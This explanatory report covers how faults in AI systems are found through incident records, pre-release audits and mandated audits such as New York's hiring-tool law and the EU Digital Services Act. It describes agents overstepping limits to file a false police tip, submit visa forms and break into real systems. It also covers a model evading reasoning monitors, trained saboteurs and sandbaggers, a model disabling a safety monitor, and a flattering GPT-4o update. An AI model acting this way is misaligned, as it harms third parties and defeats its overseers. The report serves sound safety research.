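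Many headlines nevertheless concerned the murder tip, which was easy for anyone to understand and involved a grieving family and a named city. Anthropic did not name the organisations in the other cases, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A database that relies on news articles will therefore have much more detail about the tip than about the other cases.

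Organisations like these might be better placed than an individual to detect such actions. A university can check its server logs for strange commands, and an agency that charges for data can compare the queries it answers with the payments it receives. Anthropic reports that it notified each government agency involved, but that alone doesn't show whether any of them had already noticed something odd. The police department, the only affected party in the report whose account of this is public, had not noticed anything odd beforehand.

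Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal. It explained most of the actions as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. It thought the police tip was different, since the model seemed to be producing sample content for its task and not trying to deceive anyone. The model's motive made little difference to detection, because the form would have looked the same to the police either way.

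A larger set of cases also involved government forms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's tests led to 20 visa applications on a US State Department website, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. Officials had not processed any of them when they were discovered. An official might eventually have noticed that an application made no sense, but the first had been in the system for months before the other 19 arrived.

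A developer can search for such cases on a scale that no affected party could match, though its searches can also miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. A configuration error had given a partner's test environment an internet connection it should not have had, and the models had been told they were in a simulation.

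Anthropic found three of these incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what a model did. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. In August, staff came across that set while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. The discovery was partly luck, but it depended on METR's review, which gave staff a reason to reopen the files.

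Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. It found no others of similar or greater severity, but that conclusion, published on September 9, did not rule out milder cases. Anthropic discovered the police tip less than three weeks later.

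All of this became public because Anthropic chose to publish it. During a security test in May 2026, Google's Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies by guessing. Bot Mutiny, citing *The Verge*, reports that Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google said the model had stopped each time. A researcher who coded the incident from news articles might well credit the newspaper with finding it, even if Google's staff had known for months.

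Voluntary disclosure also makes companies hard to compare. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds will add entries to the databases, and may appear less safe than one that never looks. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed Anthropic's openness but said the disclosure underlined the need for independent verification. The White House responded with a reporting mandate (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

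Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built software that blocked every action described in the report when the company tested it. Incident records are well suited to this work because they give testers examples of failures that nobody had thought to test for. But the people who built the software already knew which actions it had to block, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle actions nobody has recorded yet.

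## Experiments on testing before release

Incident databases leave out the faults that audits catch before release, but researchers can measure an audit's success by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it. They can also compare how a developer expected the model to behave, based on the tests, with how it behaved in use.

### What an evaluation involves

An auditor can check a loan-scoring model by comparing its scores with known repayments. A general-purpose model can write software, discuss a medical problem or book a flight, so developers run many separate evaluations.

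Some evaluations measure capability, meaning what a model can do at its best. SWE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Other capability tests cover dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks. A low score on these dangerous-skill tests is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform at its best.

Evaluations can also measure tendencies, meaning what the model does when it has a choice. A tester might set a programming task that has no honest solution and see whether the model reports this or fakes a result. Tendencies can differ a lot from capabilities. For example, a model may be very good at hacking but almost never do it unasked.

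In adversarial testing, which developers call *red teaming*, experts try to make the model misbehave, for instance by disguising a harmful request. They can follow up on anything odd, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further steps. Staff who know how the company wants its models to behave talk at length with each new one, in sessions they call "vibe checks". A small number of users then try the model in an *A/B test*, which compares their reactions with those to the old version. Strictly speaking, the A/B test isn't part of an ex ante audit, because these users may already be acting on the model's answers.

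### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

Developers publish many of their test results in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI released one with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, along with a summary called *Safety overview* (2026).

The most serious finding was that Astra reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability on OpenAI's own scale, the first of the company's models to do so. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

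OpenAI responded by strengthening its protections against harmful hacking, whether a user asks for it or the model does it unprompted. When its own staff work with such models, the company now runs them in stricter isolation, encrypts saved copies, and requires each model to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone may use it internally. The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows why it makes sense to test an agent before internal use as well as before sale.

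To test how Astra tends to behave, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks of the kind its staff give to AI agents. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison doesn't show whether the remaining rate is acceptable.

OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their written reasoning. This worked less well for Astra, which was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It also added automated monitoring to every outside use in which Astra operates tools.

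Six days later, OpenAI expanded the caveats in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The revised card warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Other developers' cards cover similar topics. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November card, which addresses biological threats, hacking, agent safety and malicious influence campaigns, among other topics. But the company being judged usually writes and runs the tests and decides what score is good enough. Outside testing provides some check on this. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own view that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research.

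### Auditors looking for planted faults

A system card lists what the testers found, so it can't show what they missed. To measure that, someone has to know the model's flaws in advance. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective based on *reward hacking*, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers want. They also trained it not to reveal the objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of the four found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

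Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working alone uncovered the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to an early theory. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The rate may be lower on a new problem, since Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent and to test it.

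In January 2026, Anthropic researchers ran a test closer to the company's own pre-release audits. Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build later ones, so a hostile model could sabotage its successors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An AI agent tested all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to sort them.

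He classified all five correctly. Guessing by coin toss would achieve this about once in 32 tries. In one transcript, the tester asked a model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and the model stopped the crashes by turning off all of the monitor's detection.

The AI agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them, because even the benign models misbehaved fairly often. Bowman found the other two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Pooling cases helps reveal a small difference between groups, as with the mortgage complaints, but averaging them can hide a few very serious ones.

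This test was easy in one important way because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a harder test with two partner organisations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals how capable it is. A model that sandbags on a hacking test might go on sale with too few safeguards. One team trained two models to underperform under certain conditions and prepared three benign models with odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

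After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelled all three benign models as sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

The difference between catching five out of five models and catching one out of five probably has more to do with the models than with the auditors. The opponents in Taylor and colleagues' experiment built their models to fool an audit, and they trained the underperformance in directly, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that learned to underperform by accident might be easier to catch, or harder if it could adapt to what the auditors were doing. Each experiment had only five models and one auditor or team, so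 neither result can be used as a general detection rate.

### How much access helps

Sheshadri and colleagues made the targets more varied. They started with 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into an open model using either examples of it or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to teach the model not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models.

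An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with up to ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied prompts and collect the results, raised this to 58%.

That tool doesn't look inside the model. Tools that do, such as ones that translate its internal activity into readable concepts, helped less. On models that were trained on documents and then trained not to confess with the weaker method, they raised the agent's success rate from about 40% to 47% on average. On all the models trained with the stronger method, they made the agent slightly worse. One tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

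Access to a model's internals is useful only if the auditor can interpret what it reveals. In one case, a model had learned to fake solutions to programming problems, and a tool showed that it was paying attention to the format of programming competitions. This was a good clue, but the auditing agent asked general questions about coding and missed the fault.

Access looked more useful in the earlier hidden-objective game. Anthropic found that tools for reading the model's internals and a search engine for its training data were key to winning it. *AuditBench*'s method of training on documents was inspired by that game, and models trained this way were the easiest to audit. The benefit of examining a model's internals may therefore depend on how the fault got into the model, which nobody knows in advance in a real audit.

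Permission to train the model was the most useful kind of access in the sandbagging game. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagging model performed at its full level on that test. But some benign models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training as a precaution, because it removes sandbagging whether or not anyone has detected it.

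Another reason the *AuditBench* success rates are probably too optimistic is that every model had a planted fault, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In a real audit, the model may have no fault, and each false alarm can delay a sound product. The sandbagging game did include benign models, and the auditors failed mainly by flagging them as sandbagging.

Planted faults may not resemble natural ones. Researchers add them in a short, narrow round of training, so they may leave clearer traces than faults that develop gradually. Detection rates from these experiments are best used for comparing methods and are a poor guide to the share of real faults that an audit catches.

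### Models that recognise a test

All the auditors in these experiments had to assume that a model behaves during testing much as it would in use. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and the rest from real use, to 12 models and asked them which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

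Williams and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they gave GPT-5.2 tests of the kind OpenAI runs before a release. They measured how often the model could identify a test when asked and how often it raised the subject in its own reasoning.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifies a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
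| Reasoning considers how others oversee or grade the model | 0.8–76% | 0.12% |

The model wrongly suspected a test in 5.4% of real conversations, many of them with people who were trying it out informally or wanted help with school assignments. At that rate, a model that behaved differently whenever it suspected a test would also behave differently in about one real conversation in twenty.

A model that can recognise a test may not act on it. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how often models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. Researchers can avoid asking by examining a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six open models it covers distinguish test prompts from ordinary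 ones internally. But this shows only that the information is there, and outsiders can't examine the most capable commercial models this way.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals connected with this awareness, and the models' behaviour on safety tests changed. A test can make a model look better than it is if the model behaves well because it is being observed, or worse if it behaves badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

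The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the test environment from suspicion caused by the task. Some risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a model could reasonably suspect that any such task was a test. If it would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use, the test is still a fair guide to how it would behave there. Suspicion caused by an artificial environment is a bigger problem because the model wouldn't have it in real use.

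Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its assessment, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI reran real conversations with a new model partly to avoid this problem. On all three measures in the table, the rates in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. It matters more whether the results predict what happens after release.

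Williams and colleagues checked their simulation method's predictions against about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared the method with one of OpenAI's standard evaluations, which uses real prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the standard evaluation.

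Hard prompts are useful because developers need to know how a model behaves under pressure, and a model that resists them is safer against people who mean harm. But these prompts seem to be a poor guide to whether ordinary users will see more or less of a problem.

Simulation did less well against a much simpler method, which was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, simulation gave better forecasts for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no more accurate on average, although the researchers had stated in advance that they expected it to do better. Many kinds of misbehaviour were about as common in the new model as in the old one, so assuming no change was hard to improve on. Simulation had the smaller error for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates did change noticeably. Developers most need a warning about these kinds, but nobody knows beforehand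 which ones they will be.

Even an accurate forecast may not stay accurate. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed from that model to the next, perhaps because usage shifted or OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions.

Anyone with access to a model can try a weaker version of the method. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, instead of OpenAI's private data, they were still right about 64% of the time when predicting which of two models would do better. Agents are harder to simulate, because what they do depends on files and websites that change. In a trial with coding tasks from OpenAI staff, another AI model imitated the tools' responses. When it had enough information about the original task, a model asked to pick out the real session was right only about half the time.

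A developer may also reinterpret its own tests after seeing its models in use. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its newest models as "very low". It raised the rating to "low" for Claude Fable 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents came to light.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers rarely explain in detail how a fault got through their tests, but OpenAI did so for a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra training signal. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

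The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no test for it in its release process. The company gave the good results more weight than a few testers' unease and launched the update.

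OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours, so the public had the update for roughly five days.

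This failure was frequent and visible, so an audit ought to catch it. Flattery isn't technically difficult to detect either. In the *AuditBench* experiments, an agent using ordinary chat reliably identified the models that researchers had trained to flatter. OpenAI missed the problem because its tests didn't check for it, and running the same tests more times would not have helped. Some testers sensed a problem, but they had no measurement to weigh against the favourable results.

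The case also casts doubt on the idea that affected parties are good judges of harm. The trial users were affected parties, and they gave the flattering model good ratings. Each of them saw only their own conversations, where the praise may have seemed deserved. Flattery is easier to recognise in an answer to someone else, which may be why the fault that individual ratings had not revealed became obvious once people complained publicly and posted screenshots.

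OpenAI mentions both user feedback and its own internal signals without separating the two, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to contestation. Either way, detection was fast because ChatGPT had a huge number of users and the fault appeared in everyday conversation.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the A/B test results look good.

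### Dangers that no one has met yet

Nobody could have complained about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability before its release, because it hadn't hurt anyone. The people affected by a dangerous capability see it only when somebody uses it, and the first use may be a serious attack. Testers can measure the capability earlier by having the model try to break into a protected system under controlled conditions.

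A developer that finds such a capability doesn't have to cancel the release. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one model in two versions. Anthropic judged that, without safeguards, people could misuse the model's skills in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. The public version therefore passes questions on some topics to a less capable model. A small group of organisations that defend computer systems got the other version, which has some of these limits removed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models.

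Controlled testing can also reveal faults that their victims would have no reason to suspect. Someone who asks a model about foreign policy can't tell from one answer that the model leans towards Russia. If a model sabotages safety research inside a company, the people who eventually suffer may be users of a later model, who will never see the damaged code. When a model deliberately does badly on a test, the only immediate harm is that the auditor is misled.

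However, safeguards create errors that people can report. Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests, although they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A network engineer whose harmless requests keep getting the weaker model's answers has a reason to complain. Nobody has a similar reason to complain that a safeguard is too loose until someone gets past it and does harm.

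## Audits required by law

The auditors in those experiments wanted to find a fault. An auditor doing a legally required audit is often in a more awkward position, because the organisation being audited may choose the auditor, pay them and decide what data to hand over. New York City's law on hiring software and the EU's rules for large online platforms have produced enough audits to show how this works in practice.

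### New York City's bias audits

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or screens people for jobs and promotions. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may use such a tool only if they ensure that it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must renew the audit every year and post a summary on its website. Enforcement began in July 2023, when no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

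This is formally an ex ante audit, but *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 reports covering 116 audits and found that three-quarters of the reports used data from real hiring. An employer can rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so the audit may come before that employer first uses the tool but after the tool has rejected people elsewhere.

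The main result of each audit is the *impact ratio*, which divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. In Gerchick and colleagues' example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. This just meets the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb by which US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 must publish the result, but the law does not stop it from using the tool.

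The ratio also doesn't reflect how many people applied. With 100 men and 100 women, a fair tool would produce a gap this large by chance about 15% of the time. Yet the lender's model that approves 50% of men and 45% of equally qualified women has a ratio of 0.9, which satisfies the four-fifths rule even if thousands more women would have received loans at the men's approval rate.

For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's.

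Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the ratio leaves them out. The first example could have had another 20 applicants who didn't state their sex, all of them women. If the tool had rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and their ratio 0.67. If it had advanced them all, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

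The law requires results only for sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can miss discrimination by age or disability. The law also lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, since a tool that chose people at random would usually score close to 1.

Some audits could not have found anything. The law allows "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results had no clear connection to how the tool treats people.

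Even so, the audits revealed gaps that no rejected applicant could have seen. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, or race and sex together. Some may be due to small groups, but they would still help a regulator decide where to look.

### Employers who posted nothing

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

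The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent their notices by email. The city's rules also cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how their recruiters treat the score. Outsiders can't see how recruiters treat it, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, which is the problem *Null Compliance* is named after.

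Employers also have a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio might help someone bring one. Published audits may therefore show better results than unpublished ones. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of 386 impact ratios in the reports collected for *Null Compliance* were above 0.8. They also found that about half of audits contain a lower ratio, which is possible because one report can contain dozens of ratios.

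### An audit duty that depends on complaints

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that the city had received very few complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on an IT company's blog, gives the number as two.

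Part of the problem was that 311, the city's general helpline, misrouted complaints. The Comptroller's staff posed as members of the public and called it to complain about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) gives the count as three correctly routed calls out of 12. The city told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

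But misrouted calls can't explain most of the shortage of complaints. If real complainants' calls were misrouted as often as the test calls, the two complaints received would imply about eight attempts, which is still very few for a city of more than eight million people. The process of contesting a decision probably failed much earlier. Applicants learn about a hiring tool mainly from the employer's notice, and an employer that ignores the law may not send one. Even applicants who suspect that software rejected them can't tell whether the employer gave the software's score enough weight for the law to apply. The law also doesn't let applicants sue over a missing audit.

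DCWP had also done a small review of its own, which checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned matters such as the quality of the companies' audits, the data used in them and the independence of the auditors who did them. Nobody has established that all 17 were real violations, but even if only half were, the city's review would have missed most of them.

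The 32 companies came from lists, compiled at Cornell University and by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), of employers that had already published audits. Both reviews therefore covered only companies that had made some visible effort to comply, and neither could show how many employers had failed to publish a required audit.

It isn't entirely clear how much the city could have enforced the law without complaints. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed and rarely used. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to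 study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them.

The agency's leadership has changed since that reply. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the commissioner, Sam Levine, has taken a more aggressive approach since arriving about ten months earlier. It also reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. More staff could help the agency look for employers that nobody has complained about.

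Connecticut has since passed a law that borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of audits. It applies to hiring tools from October 2027. Cunningham and Witt note that when someone claims discrimination, courts may consider whether the employer tested its software for bias. That gives employers a reason to commission an audit voluntarily, but, as in Shavell's model, only if they think somebody might sue.

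### Yearly audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act requires much broader audits. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit of platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large because they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company pays for the audit, as Google (2025) notes in its own report. The auditor gives a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion on the company's compliance with each legal duty, and recommends changes if the opinion isn't "positive". These audits are closer to police patrols than to audits done before release, because they examine services already in use.

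In the first round of audits, published in 2024, every service except Wikipedia received a negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In the second round, in late 2025, KPMG counted 19 platforms with negative overall opinions. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and only Stripchat, an adult webcam site, received a fully positive one.

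These results sound worse than they are. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 79% of the opinions on individual duties were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. These figures are consistent with the overall results if one or two failed duties are enough to make an overall opinion negative. A negative overall opinion therefore doesn't distinguish a platform with one minor failing from one with many serious ones.

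It is hard to tell whether the auditors found faults that user appeals had missed, because appeals are about whether a platform should have removed a particular post, while auditors check whether the platform fulfils duties such as having a proper complaints system. Auditors often criticised complaint handling, but users who had struggled with the appeal forms already knew about some of those problems. Auditors can also check duties that give users little reason to appeal, such as the duty to let people label posts as advertising. *DSA Audits*, by the DSA Observatory, a research project that follows the law, compared eight platforms on this duty. All eight passed, although their auditors had interpreted it differently.

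A pass may also depend on a standard the platform chose. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that some reports disclosed compliance benchmarks the platforms had defined themselves. Readers can at least judge a disclosed benchmark, but meeting it doesn't necessarily mean the platform has met the public's expectations.

The audits could be especially useful for checking the figures that platforms publish about their moderation. Outsiders couldn't tell which of TikTok's two conflicting totals was right, but an auditor with access to the company's records might be able to. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) analysed the audit reports of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified such data. Pecher and Srba (2026) examined the audits of algorithms at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and noted that little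 is known about how well these audits ensure compliance.

KPMG, Deloitte and EY did almost all the first audits, and in many cases they already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. The exceptions were Wikipedia, which used Holistic AI, and X, which used FTI Consulting.

FTI was more critical than its peers, and some of its findings against X concerned duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that X changed firms because of the criticism. Only two of the 19 platforms changed auditors between the rounds, although nearly all had received a negative overall opinion, so platforms seem able to tolerate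 one. They may be less tolerant of an auditor who supports the regulator's case against them, and other auditors will have noticed what happened to FTI.

### Whether audits mainly provide cover

Some critics fear "audit washing", in which weak audits make harmful systems look safe. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples in New York. One software vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't state how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool.

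Voluntary audits have had similar problems. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews. The auditor reviewed the documents for only one of the company's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. HireVue controlled the publicity and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the report. Anyone who heard only that HireVue had been audited would probably have imagined something more thorough.

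An audit like this may be worse than none if it discourages people from looking further, though nobody has measured how often that happens. New York's audits did put racial gaps on the public record. Their weakness was that no one had to act on those gaps. Raji and colleagues share many of the critics' concerns, but they argue that an audit's results depend on how lawmakers design it. They draw on studies of audits in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields.

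### Who picks and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence concerns auditors' independence. In a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central fund instead of by the firms they inspected. Studies of car emissions tests show that competition can make tests less accurate. Drivers who can choose a testing station are less likely to return to one that fails their car, and stations with more opportunities to sell other services pass more cars that should fail.

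Familiarity, like money, can influence auditors. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. The evidence for making companies change auditors regularly is mixed, because an auditor who stays also learns where to look. Losing that knowledge would be a real drawback with a system as complicated as a large platform.

New York and the EU call auditors independent but let the audited organisation hire and pay them. Raji and colleagues would prefer a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay. They also suggest a board to supervise auditors, like the one the United States created after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and many people think the firm tolerated false accounts because it feared losing such a lucrative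 client.

### Access and the right questions

An independent auditor still needs to see actual conditions. When the accounting firm PwC inspected working conditions at suppliers, managers selected the information and interviews beforehand, and the audits missed several major violations. A study of 205 English hospitals found that patients thought the wards were cleaner during inspection periods. Another study found that unannounced visits gave better information about care in nursing homes. An AI model that can detect that it is being tested raises the same difficulty, but a developer can't solve it just by keeping the test date secret.

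Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness of AI audits. Companies often object that outsiders might learn their secrets, but an auditor can test a model without receiving a copy. NIST, for example, lets companies run their models through a special interface for its regular tests of face recognition.

Those tests also show that access isn't enough. For years, NIST didn't compare error rates between demographic groups. It began to do so after *Gender Shades*, an audit by outside researchers, and in 2019 reported that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST was already running the tests and could have found this common fault earlier, but, as with OpenAI's sycophantic update, the auditors hadn't measured it.

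Outside auditors are valuable partly because they ask different questions, but they face legal risks that a hired auditor doesn't. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Raji and colleagues propose accrediting a wide range of auditors, including journalists and public interest groups, and defining when they could be liable. An auditor who sold a company's data to a competitor could lose their accreditation.

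Common standards would also make audit results easier to compare. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. But regulators have less experience checking software for bias than inspecting kitchens, and standards can become so detailed that auditors follow a checklist instead of using their judgment.

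### Acting on the findings

Publishing the results can put pressure on a company, but not reliably. One study found that food businesses followed safety rules better when inspectors had to disclose their findings. Other disclosure schemes had little effect, and some restaurant grading systems had inflated grades and drew inspectors away from more serious hazards. As a compromise, American accounting regulators reward an audit firm for fixing certain problems within 12 months by keeping their criticism of those problems private.

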